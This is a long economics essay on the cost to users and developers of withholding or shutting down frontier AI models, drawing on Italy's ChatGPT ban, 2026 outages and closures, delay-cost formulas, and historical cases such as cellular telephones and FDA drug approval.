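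A VPN can get around a restriction based on location, but it can't defeat an identity check, and it would have been useless in June 2026, when Anthropic turned Fable 5 off for every customer. In those cases a user's only quick remedy is to switch to another model, and in 2026 users had several to choose from.

Italians had few substitutes for ChatGPT during the ban. Google's chatbot Bard did not open in Europe until July 2023, according to Bonabi and colleagues and a study of Italian firms by Bertomeu and co-authors, although Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that it was accessible during the ban. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, still worked. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether developers switched to it by comparing programming languages that Copilot fully supported with languages it didn't. Activity fell by 5.2 percent in the supported languages and 8.5 percent in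 the others. They read the two results as similar, which is fair given how imprecise the estimates are, though switching would also produce a smaller drop in the supported languages.

The ban therefore resembles losing all chatbots more than losing the best of several. Italian developers would probably have lost less than 6.4 percent in the spring of 2023 if a slightly weaker chatbot had been available. In 2026, the loss from withholding a frontier model could exceed 6.4 percent, because people now use AI for far more of their work.

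### What Italian share prices measured

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected stock prices. They sorted Italian firms by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or improve, and compared them with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The more exposed Italian firms lost about 9 percent of their value during the ban relative to less exposed ones, and smaller and newer firms lost the most.

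That 9 percent is too large to be the cost of four weeks without ChatGPT. A firm's share price reflects its profits over many years, so a firm worth 15 years of profit would lose only about half a percent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Either investors were reacting mainly to something longer-lasting, such as the prospect of stricter AI rules in Italy, or the estimate is partly noise. Prices didn't rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits the first explanation. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged confidence in these firms' long-term prospects.

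The result is also relative. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change, so some of the exposed firms' losses may have been gains for others. Multiplying 9 percent by the value of Italy's exposed firms would give a very large number, but part of it could be transfers.

The evidence on financial analysts comes closer to measuring lost work. During the ban, analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms. In a later, peer-reviewed paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues also used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts were using less AI.

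### Outages and the June shutdown

Outages are natural experiments too, and they have become more common. Ookla, which tracks internet services, counted the days on which user complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four large AI apps had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

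Complaints about outages don't measure lost output, but outages could be used to estimate it. When Claude fails, ChatGPT usually still works, so an outage removes one developer's models and leaves the substitutes, much as withholding does. A researcher could compare the output of programmers who use Claude with that of programmers who use something else on the same day. The result would probably overstate a lasting loss, because people have no time to prepare for an outage. It would also miss work that they finish the next morning, unless the researcher counted the following days too.

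The June shutdown is harder to study than the Italian ban. Fable 5 disappeared everywhere at once, so no neighbouring country can serve as a comparison. It had also been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have rebuilt their work around it. A small drop in output in June would therefore be weak evidence of the effect of withdrawing a model after a year of use.

Long use may increase the loss from a withdrawal by weakening the skills people fall back on. Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn a new programming library in 2025, half of them with AI help. Those with help scored 50 percent on a later quiz and the others 67 percent, according to aleximas. Xu, Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains* that AI failures can impair people's judgment as well as remove the help. However, developers took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages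 during the Italian ban, which suggests that access helps learning, though that estimate is only marginally significant. If skills do fade, the loss from withdrawing a model people depend on is larger than the loss from launching it late.

### Why national statistics show so little

If AI saves workers a lot of time, output per hour should be rising faster across the economy. Early in 2026 it seemed to be. The economist Jason Furman noted that US output per hour outside farming had grown 2.8 percent in a year and stood 2.2 percent above a forecast made before the pandemic. By November he was more cautious, calling the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in "The AI Boom's Two Engines". US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the third quarter showed output per hour up 2.1 percent from a year earlier.

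Furman also estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. The gain comes from spending on construction and equipment, which counts as output whether or not anyone gets more work done with the models, so it doesn't measure the value of AI to its users.

In Denmark, too, workers reported time savings that did not show up in their pay or hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combines surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI with official records of pay and hours. Where employers provided chatbots and training, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Earnings and hours had not changed two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the study could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result even for intensive users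 and for workers who reported large gains. AI may still have saved time, with employers keeping the gains or workers using the time for breaks or extra checking.

A large saving on a task can become a small one for a firm for several reasons. Researchers tend to choose tasks that AI does well, and they often train people to use it. Jobs also include work that AI doesn't speed up. In an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, those who used an AI tool spent 31 percent less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. Firms may also have to reorganise before they see larger gains.

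Even without these problems, national statistics could not detect the loss of one model. With Acemoglu's task and labour shares, AI that saves 45 percent of the time on a task and is used for 30 percent of exposed work would raise output by about 1.5 percent, spread over several years. A model that saves 4 percent more time than its closest substitute would add less than 0.14 percent over a full year, even if everyone who uses AI used that model. Closing it for 19 days would reduce a year's output by less than 0.01 percent. The absence of a dip in US productivity in June 2026 would therefore be almost no evidence about the size of the loss.

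Company-level figures are more useful as a check. A survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, described by aleximas, implied that AI raised labour productivity by about 0.8 percent in 2025 in finance and high-skill services, the sectors that gained most. For the consulting firm in the example, that is roughly $80,000, about a fifth of the $385,000 that the trials imply. If the advantage of the strongest model shrinks in the same proportion, the firm would lose about $7,000 a year without it instead of $34,200. The executives expected a gain of more than 2 percent in these sectors in 2026, and if they were right, the trial-based figure is a much smaller overestimate.

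## The cost of a delay over time, with the record of earlier technologies

Estimates of a model's value, at home or at work, are usually given in dollars per month. Multiplying that rate by the number of months the model is withheld gives the right total only if every month with the model is worth the same. Benefits usually grow after a launch, as more people buy the model and existing users find more uses for it. A one-month delay can therefore cost users a low-value early month or a high-value later one, which in the example below are worth $50 million and $550 million.

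### Which month is lost

Let B(t) be the benefit per month, t months after launch, beyond what the next-best model would have given. Let r be the monthly discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down benefits that come later. The present value of the whole path is

V = ∫ e^(−rt) B(t) dt, from t = 0 onward

Suppose a delay of d months simply moves the path back, so that users get the same benefits in the same order, d months later. Each benefit shrinks by the factor e^(−rd), and

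loss = (1 − e^(−rd)) V

If a technology's monthly benefit rises in a straight line from zero to $100 million over two years and then stays there, a one-month delay costs about $94 million at a discount rate of 0.5 percent a month. Users would have gained only about $2 million in the first month, but the delay also keeps them a month behind for the rest of the two-year rise, so the total loss is nearly one month of the full benefit.

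This formula suits technologies that people use for decades, such as telephones or antibiotics, but frontier models last only months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. If a model's replacement arrives on a fixed date, T months after the planned launch, a delay shortens the time the model is in use, and the loss depends on why the benefits grow.

One possibility is that users have to learn each model afresh. Benefits then depend on the time since launch, and a model that starts d months late never reaches the last d months of its path:

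loss = ∫ B(t) dt, from T − d to T

The other possibility is that skill carries over between models. During the delay people go on learning with the next-best model, and when the stronger one arrives they use it as well as they would have done anyway. They lose only the first d months:

loss = ∫ B(t) dt, from 0 to d

Suppose a model has a six-month life, and its benefits rise in a straight line from nothing to $600 million a month, for a total of $1.8 billion. If it launches a month late and users have to learn it from scratch, they lose the first month's $50 million and then gain $100 million a month less than they would have for the remaining five months, a total loss of $550 million. If their skill carries over, they lose only the $50 million.

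| Delay | Loss if users learn each model afresh | Loss if skill carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | $250 million | $9 million |
| 1 month | $550 million | $50 million |
| 2 months | $1,000 million | $200 million |
| 3 months | $1,350 million | $450 million |
| 6 months | $1,800 million | $1,800 million |

These figures leave out discounting, which would change them by less than 3 percent. In the right-hand column the loss grows with the square of the delay, so a two-month closure causes four times the loss of a one-month closure. Most of the 2026 closures lasted two or three weeks, so their losses would be small if skill carries over.

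Users may also keep only part of their skill and so start partway along the path. In this example, if they keep a share c of what they would have learned, a one-month delay costs $550 million minus $500 million times c. If they keep 80 percent, the loss is $150 million.

All of this assumes the successor arrives on time. If the developer's next model also arrives a month late, the delayed model is still in use for its full six months, but users stay a month behind through every later generation. The first formula then applies again, with V covering the whole series of models.

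### How quickly people take up a new model

The two cases differ by a factor of 11 because benefits rise steeply in the example. If benefits reached their full level on the first day, every month would be worth the same, and it would not matter which month users lost. The speed of take-up therefore affects both the size of the early losses and how much the estimate depends on the question of skill.

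On OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers, Fradkin found that usage of a new model jumps at launch and settles within a few weeks. This held even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had no record of leading the benchmarks. Its usage kept rising after the jump, but more slowly, and the whole marketplace was growing at the time. If benefits follow usage, and the model in the example reaches its plateau after one month instead of climbing for six, the plateau must be about $327 million a month to give the same $1.8 billion in total. A one-month delay then costs $327 million if users learn afresh and half that, $164 million, if they don't.

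Developers on OpenRouter can change models by editing a line of code, so they probably switch fastest. Scientists seem to be much slower. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) follows 62 language models through 108,000 research papers. Use of each model rises, peaks and declines as newer ones appear. Models released before 2020 took three to four years to build up their use, while those released after 2022 peak within one to two years. Some of that lag is the time it takes to finish and publish a paper. Even so, scientists seem to keep using a model long after its maker has released a better one, so the successor's launch is not a good date for T. For scientists, a delay looks more like a shift of the whole path.

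Many OpenRouter users also stay with older models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a report on a workshop of economists, finds that they do so even though the leading models dominate for only a few months before others displace them. The report calls this surprising, since switching is easy there, and suggests that testing a new model is expensive or that people have built their applications around the old one. Either explanation counts against full carry-over. The report also gives the example of a bank that wants a customer service chatbot and must first fine-tune a model on its own data. If the bank has to repeat that work for each model, its situation is close to the case in which users learn afresh.

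The best evidence on the other side is that customers moved quickly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that they faced few obstacles. Carry-over is probably high between successive models from one company and lower between companies. This matters for the June shutdown because the next-best model for a Fable 5 customer was usually another Claude.

### Surveys of use, and the J-curve

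Carry-over also depends on whether people learn to use AI in general or one model in particular. Some indirect evidence comes from Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed a national sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since August 2024. In the series that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reproduce, the share who use it rose in every quarterly wave, from 45 percent in August 2024 to 56 percent in November 2025. People seem to take up AI steadily, whichever model is best at the time.

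Time savings have risen slowly too. Workers in the same survey estimate how much time AI saves them, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, on the St. Louis Fed's data service FRED, gives the results as a share of all work hours. The share was 1.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2 percent a year later. If users had to start over with every launch, time savings might stall or dip after big releases. They fell once, from 1.81 to 1.75 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and otherwise rose. This is weak support for carry-over, because an average over millions of people using different models would hide many individual setbacks, and workers are poor judges of how much time they save.

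The size of the time saving is more informative than how it has changed over time. If about 20 percent of tasks suit AI, as Acemoglu assumes, and AI cuts the time they take by 45 percent, as in Merali's trial, full use would save about 9 percent of work hours. Workers report saving about a quarter of that. At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI, while about 41 percent of workers were using generative AI for their jobs, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Adoption does not seem to depend only on what AI can do. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* concludes from the Bick survey that understanding why some workers adopt AI and others don't may be as important as understanding the technology's abilities.

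A stronger model can do more, but most workplaces use far less than existing models can do. They gain little from a new model in its early months, so a short delay does them little harm. The exceptions are users who already need more than the next-best model can do.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, pays off fully only after firms have retrained staff and rebuilt their procedures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn of this lag. National accounts mostly leave out the investment firms make during it, so measured productivity looks worse than it should while firms are investing and better than it should when the investment pays off. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape.

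The J-curve means that B(t) in a delay estimate has to be net of the cost of learning, and it could be negative in the first weeks. It also turns the question about skill into one about investment. A firm that is rebuilding its procedures around AI in general can continue with Claude Opus 4.8 while Fable 5 is unavailable, so a closure hardly slows it down. A security team that wants to reorganise around finding and exploiting software flaws automatically may be unable to begin until it has a model that can do the job. In that case, all of its benefits arrive later, and it loses months of mature use.

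On this evidence, ordinary users in 2026 were nearer to full carry-over than to none. They had a close substitute, often from the same company, and GPT-5.6's prices and test results were available to read during the 13-day wait. No study has measured carry-over directly, so an analyst should report the loss both with full carry-over and with none. Security researchers and firms with heavily customised systems should be treated separately, since the higher figure is more likely to apply to them.

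### Telephones the regulator held back

The 2026 closures are too recent to show whether such estimates hold up, so older technologies are a better test. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) estimates the value of two services that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, kept off the market. One was voice mail from the local telephone company. In 1981 AT&T asked for permission to offer it, but the FCC refused, and a court ruling then barred the local companies that AT&T had to spin off from offering it. They introduced it in 1990, which Hausman estimates was five to seven years late. The other was the cellular telephone. Engineers had the technology ready in the early 1970s, but the FCC could not decide who should run the networks, and service began only in late 1983.

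Hausman valued each service as the area under its demand curve between the actual price and what he called the "virtual price", the price at which nobody would buy it.

Hausman estimated demand for voice mail from sales in 18 states between 1991 and 1994. He found a price elasticity of 1.61 and a gain to consumers of $1.27 billion a year. With a straight-line demand curve, the gain was about $480 million. That curve puts the virtual price at $13 a month, which he thought low, because a small business would otherwise have had to pay about $25 a month for a second line. Using $25 as the virtual price gave a gain of $2.1 billion.

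For cellular service he used prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993. The demand elasticity was only 0.51, too low for the constant-elasticity formula, so he counted the area under the demand curve only up to the price people had paid in 1985, which gave $49.8 billion a year. A straight-line demand curve gave $24.2 billion, but it implied that demand would fall to zero at $97 a month, and some subscribers in his data already paid $125. He settled on a range of $31 billion to $50 billion.

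To put a dollar value on the delay, Hausman then estimated what consumers would have gained in 1983 if cellular service had already been available for ten years.

| Assumption about 1983 | Consumers' loss in that year (1994 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher, demand lower to match | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher, and demand half the 1994 level | $16.7 billion |

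He estimated the total loss from the delay at close to $100 billion. In effect he used the first formula, counting the loss as a year of mature demand, which is reasonable for a service that people went on using for decades.

In one of two comments printed with the paper, Ariel Pakes objected that a demand curve estimated from ordinary prices gives little information about demand at prices nobody has ever paid, where most of the surplus lies. He trusted the simple lower bounds more than the econometrics. On that basis he accepted a loss on the order of $20 billion a year for cellular service and thought the voice-mail figure, if anything, implausibly low. He also noted that Hausman had counted neither the sellers' lost profit nor any benefit from waiting.

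Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, disputed the comparison case. A cellular handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so service in the 1970s would have cost far more than 50 percent extra. An earlier decision might also have produced a worse market, because the FCC planned in the mid-1970s to license a single operator but had licensed two competing ones by the 1980s.

Rosston's first objection applies to AI. Mythos 5, launched in June, was much cheaper than Mythos Preview. Anyone who values the 63 days of restricted access at June prices assumes that the company could have supplied in April what it could supply only in June. The correct estimate uses a higher price and a smaller quantity for April, which makes the loss smaller.

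Hausman's use of mature demand does not suit frontier models. Cellular service in 1983 had no close rival and would have been used for decades. A frontier model has a close rival and a successor on the way, so a full year of mature demand would include benefits that come from the successor.

His account also shows that advance estimates can be badly wrong. Around the time of its break-up, AT&T predicted about 1 million cellular subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. A contemporary who relied on that forecast would have missed nearly all of the loss. Forecasts for a withheld model could be just as wrong in either direction, so usage after the eventual launch is much better evidence.

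*Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a later study of Indiana's telephone regulation, found that when the state moved to lighter rules, approval delays nearly disappeared and the telephone company created new services at three times the old rate. Some of the loss under the old rules had come from services that the company never developed, and a delay formula leaves out that loss.

### Slower and faster approval of drugs

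The longest-running argument about delay concerns medicines. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 Congress also required them to prove that it works. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that introductions of new chemical compounds fell from about 42 a year before the law to 16 a year after it. A regression on data from before the law predicted 41 a year for the later period.

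He then valued the missing drugs from the demand for new drugs relative to old ones in the same category, so his estimate is similar to the incremental surplus of a withheld model. Demand was hard to estimate. Regressing quantity on price gave an elasticity of 0.7, and reversing the regression gave one about ten times as large, so he took the midpoint of the two sets of estimates. The surplus from one year's new drugs fell by $42 million a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, those losses have a present value of $420 million, and the law caused a loss of that size with each year's new drugs. After subtracting the money that consumers no longer wasted on useless drugs, he put the net loss at $300 million to $400 million a year. Once a smaller effect on prices is included, the law was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

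That figure covers drugs that never reached the market. Peltzman examined delay in a companion study. According to Reason magazine (1973), he calculated that delaying a drug like streptomycin, which treats tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion, while two years of extra testing might save $100 million by preventing a disaster like thalidomide, which caused birth defects. He judged the first event at least as likely as the second.

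The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other critics replied that Peltzman had not separated the law's effect from other causes. Companies may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s, and thalidomide had made firms and doctors more cautious. Policy makers gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 Cato Institute essay.

Better data on drug approval delays became available after 1992, when Congress introduced fees that companies paid the FDA in return for deadlines on its decisions. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, attributes about two-thirds of the fall to the new system. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that faster approval benefited producers by $11 billion to $13 billion and consumers by $5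 billion to $19 billion. It also estimates that patients gained 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. Philipson and Sun put the total gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $16.6 billion.

A single drug, the painkiller Vioxx, puts those results in doubt. It came on the market in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Tomas Philipson and his colleagues had counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx in the reports that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues instead compared patients' medical records and estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, 44 percent of them fatal. The lower figure would mean about 39,000 deaths. At the 16.2 years of life lost per death that Philipson's group used, that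 is about 630,000 years, twice the highest estimate of the years that faster approval had saved.

Another FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model. A different objection follows from the delay formulas, which apply to harms as well as benefits. The user fees shortened reviews by less than a year. If the FDA would have approved Vioxx anyway, a little later, the fees brought the heart attacks forward, and perhaps added some, but they didn't cause all of them.

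The distinction between mature and early months also separates drug makers from patients. A patent runs for a fixed term whether or not the drug is on sale, so a company that gets approval a year late loses roughly the last and best year of protected sales. Patients can keep taking the drug after the patent expires, so for them the whole path of benefits shifts later. The arrival of a better rival affects an AI developer much as patent expiry affects a drug maker, but it also ends most of the model's benefit to users.

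In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) calculates that the fast approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. He also argues that studies of drug regulation are incomplete if they ignore the untested treatments that people use while they wait. When a frontier model is withheld, people may similarly use the next-best model, which can bring its own risks. For instance, a security team without access to a filtered frontier model might use an open-weight model with no safeguards, which would reduce the team's own loss but possibly raise the danger to others.

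### Golden Rice and self-driving cars

Golden Rice, which scientists announced in 2000, contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A shortage of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in introducing the rice. They also calculated that the delay made economic sense only if the Indian government saw costs of at least $199 million a year in approving it.

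Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was late mainly because breeders had not yet produced a variety that grew well enough in farmers' fields. If they are right, nobody could have sold the rice yet even without the delays caused by regulators and campaigners, and most of the 1.4 million years were lost because plant breeding is difficult. The same question applies to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic may not have been able to launch safely in April.

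Vitamin A capsules are a substitute for Golden Rice, so the rice adds less when more children receive the capsules. Comparing the rice with no treatment therefore overstates the loss from delaying it, just as comparing Fable 5 with no AI overstates the loss from withholding it.

Delaying self-driving cars can also slow their improvement. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the research organisation RAND, simulated hundreds of possible futures for US roads. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The early launch saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios, in many cases hundreds of thousands over 30 years. This was partly because the cars replaced human drivers sooner and partly because, in the simulations, they improved with experience on the road.

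The result depends on knowing that the cars are 10 percent safer to begin with. An earlier RAND study, which Kalra also co-wrote, found that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has similarly objected to the claim that delay leads to deaths, because nobody can count the lives lost by waiting without first knowing that the cars save any.

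Developers also improve frontier models by learning from the failures and misuse that customers turn up, and a closure slows that learning. But developers can still learn from a model that 200 organizations use every day. Anthropic missed experience with ordinary customers, such as the harmless coding requests that the new classifier flagged too often after Fable 5 came back in July. An estimate could count that missing experience in the loss, but only for the weeks by which it delayed a better version of the filter.

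## Developers' lost profit and the effect on later innovation

A closure also reduces the developer's sales. The lost revenue is much larger than society's loss, because customers spend much of the money on other models and the developer needs less computing. If the developer's lost profit would have paid for research, the closure could also delay better models.

### From missing revenue to lost surplus

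Suppose a developer would have earned $100 million in revenue from its strongest model during a closure, and every seller spends 40% of its revenue on computing. Customers instead spend $50 million on the developer's older models and $30 million on rivals' models, and keep the other $20 million.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Lost sales of the withheld model | −100 |
| Extra sales of the developer's older models | +50 |
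| Computing the developer no longer needs | +20 |
| **Change in the developer's profit** | **−30** |
| Change in rivals' profit ($30 million of sales, less $12 million of computing) | +18 |
| **Sellers' combined loss (S in the loss equation)** | **−12** |

The $12 million is the profit on the $20 million that customers stopped spending. If they only postponed some of that spending until the model came back, S is even smaller. Users' lost surplus is an additional loss.

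This result depends on all sellers having the same profit margin. *Kimi* (2026), from the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that closed developers keep more than 80 percent of their revenue after the cost of serving customers, while companies that serve open-weight models keep 40 to 45 percent. Prices differ even more. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens and MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.15, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture*.

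At those margins, when a customer moves a million output tokens from Opus to MiniMax, Anthropic loses about $20 of profit and MiniMax's host gains about 50 cents. The customer saves $23.85, but she had paid that premium because she expected Claude to be worth at least that much more to her. Her savings therefore don't offset the sellers' combined loss of about $19.50, which is a real loss to society. If she had moved to an equally priced rival with the same margin, the sellers' combined loss would have been zero.

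### When chips are scarce

The table treats the developer's unused computing as money saved, which may be wrong when chips are scarce. AI chips cost far more to buy than to run, so companies keep them busy. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Ben Thompson argues that the real cost of serving one customer is therefore being unable to serve another. Microsoft's finance chief, for example, told investors that its cloud business would have grown by more than 40 percent if it had received all the company's newest chips, many of which went to Microsoft's own products and research.

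The effect appears in the earlier example, where a user values the withheld model at $50 a month and the next-best model at $40. Serving her takes $8 of computing a month on the withheld model and $6 on the next-best, which is four and three chip-hours if a chip-hour costs $2. Suppose one developer sells both models, for $20 and $15 a month, and has 1,200 chip-hours a month, too few to serve everyone who wants to buy.

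| Model running on the 1,200 chip-hours | Users served | Value to users | Developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld model | 300 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Next-best model | 400 | $16,000 | $6,000 |

Here withholding the stronger model costs the developer nothing and raises total value by $1,000. The 300 users lose $5 of surplus each, but 100 people whom the developer would have turned away gain $25 each. If chips had been plentiful, withholding the model would have caused a loss of $8 per user.

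The loss can also be large when chips are scarce. If the 300 users valued the stronger model at $80 each, withholding it would lose $8,000 of value. In general, the loss per chip-hour is the value of the work the withheld model would have done minus the value of whatever the chips do instead.

Chips were scarce for much of 2026. Three days after announcing its Kimi K3 model in July, the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Thompson predicted in April that Anthropic would buy more capacity at a high price. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic did so in the third quarter, and that the purchases turned its second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a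 loss. Where a developer can rent extra chips, the rental price roughly measures the value of a freed chip-hour.

Thompson also saw commercial reasons for keeping Mythos Preview closed. Anthropic was short of computing capacity for its existing models, and opening the new one to flat-rate subscribers would have made the shortage worse. A closed model is also harder for rivals to distil, which helps Anthropic keep its prices up. If he is right, Anthropic gave up little profit during the 63 days of restricted access and might have limited access even without the security concern. In that case, the public's loss came partly from a shortage of chips and would have occurred anyway.

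This reasoning applies less well to the June shutdown, which the government imposed on a model that Anthropic had already chosen to sell. But the chips that had been running Fable 5 could still run Anthropic's other models, which stayed on sale.

### The cost-recovery window

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in June 2026 that delays also threaten future models. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay uses up some of that time. He added that investors are building data centres on the assumption that US companies can sell to the whole world. By July Ball was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, so he has an interest in the question.

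Suppose a model costs $2.2 billion to develop and is expected to earn $100 million a week, after computing costs, for the 26 weeks until rivals match it, or $2.6 billion in total. A two-week delay reduces that to $2.4 billion, which still covers the development cost. If the developer expects a five-week delay, it can expect to earn only $2.1 billion and shouldn't develop the model.

A delay stops a model from being developed only if the developer expects the delay and the model was close to breaking even. An unexpected closure comes after the developer has spent the training money. It leaves the developer poorer, but affects later projects only if it reduces the funds available for them or makes another closure seem more likely.

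The June shutdown was serious by Ball's measure. The 19 lost days were about a fifth of Fable 5's time as Anthropic's best public model, since Fable 5.1 replaced it in September. But a delay shortens the time a developer has to recover its costs only if rivals keep arriving on schedule. If a government delays every developer by the same amount, competition also arrives later, and the developer still recovers its costs in full, apart from interest, but at a later date. Thompson (2026) suggests in *Frontier Overhangs* that slower progress at the frontier could even suit the leading companies by giving them time to deal with the overhangs that rapid advances create.

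### Revenue and investment after June

Anthropic's accounts provide a partial test, since the closure fell entirely within the second quarter. The company's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that earlier in the second quarter it had told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of about $559 million. It beat both figures despite losing its best model for 19 days. That forecast may not have included any sales of Fable 5, so beating it doesn't show what the model would have added.

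Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter, with Fable 5 back on sale from the first day. Revenue grew 46 percent from the second quarter, when it had more than doubled, a slowdown that Nolan (2026) highlights in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Some customers may have left for good after the shutdown, but OpenAI had also launched GPT-5.6, Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, and Anthropic was short of chips. Company revenue totals can't separate these causes.

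The shutdown does not seem to have reduced Anthropic's willingness to invest. According to Rijo, its amended filing in November showed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) describes those commitments as having grown. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable 5 would have brought in a quarter of that, and all those customers had stopped buying from Anthropic, 19 days would have cost it about $600 million in revenue. Anthropic spent more than eight times as much on short-term computing in the following quarter.

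Developers also kept releasing new models, including Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 series. This is weaker evidence that development didn't slow, because they had probably started work on those models, and paid for much of it, before June. Any effect of that month's lost income would appear in models released in 2027, and nobody can observe how good those models would have been without the closure.

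Current profits alone could not fund the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a successor trained six months later costs about 55 percent more. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare AI developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its scanner revenue to stay ahead of competitors and needed a rescue by 1980. Developers in this position depend on investors, who care more about many years of future sales than about one month's.

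Ball's point about global demand is therefore stronger than his point about weeks. A permanent list of 100 approved customers would shrink the market investors are paying for, while a 13-day preview hardly changes it.

A closure may speed up research, since the developer can use the idle chips for experiments. It can also use the withheld model to help build the next one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes banning developers from using a model this way until it has been public for at least 90 days. Under that rule, a 19-day delay in a model's launch would also delay its use in building a successor, which could push back every later model.

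### How much innovators keep

Developers' profits are usually a small part of what an invention is worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that they captured about 7 percent at first, and that competition then reduced their profits by about 20 percent a year. Customers received most of the rest through lower prices.

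Dividing a developer's lost profit by Nordhaus's 2.2 percent would overstate society's loss. For the developer that lost $30 million in the first table, it would give almost $1.4 billion. Nordhaus measured an invention's value over the technology it replaced, for as long as people use it, including after rivals copy it. Excluded users still have the next-best model, which already provides most of that value. In the single-user example, sellers bore $3 of the $8 total loss, or about 38 percent.

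Nordhaus's ratio is more relevant to a model that developers never build. If an expected delay makes a project slightly unprofitable, the developer gives up almost nothing by cancelling it, but users could lose a great deal. How much they lose depends on whether another developer builds something similar. When several companies are racing to develop the same abilities, part of each company's expected profit comes from taking customers from the others, so users may lose much less from a cancelled project than Nordhaus's ratio implies.

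Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to keep passing most of the value to users, because businesses can switch AI suppliers with a small configuration change and cheap open-weight models limit the prices of closed ones. A restriction that removes a strong competitor could weaken this competition. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) uses a theoretical model of a country that buys AI from a foreign seller with market power. In the model, usage fees raise costs for the firms that use AI, and access fees reduce the number of firms and the variety available to consumers.

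In the paper's model, a price rise can also hurt workers whom AI has already displaced. Normally, when a machine becomes more expensive, the workers it replaced become more attractive to employers. But if AI is still cheaper than rehiring them, they stay displaced and also pay more for what they buy. The paper calls this "double harm". It requires a lasting price rise, and there was little sign of one in June 2026. While Fable 5 was off the market, OpenAI priced GPT-5.6 Sol's input tokens at half of Fable 5's price.

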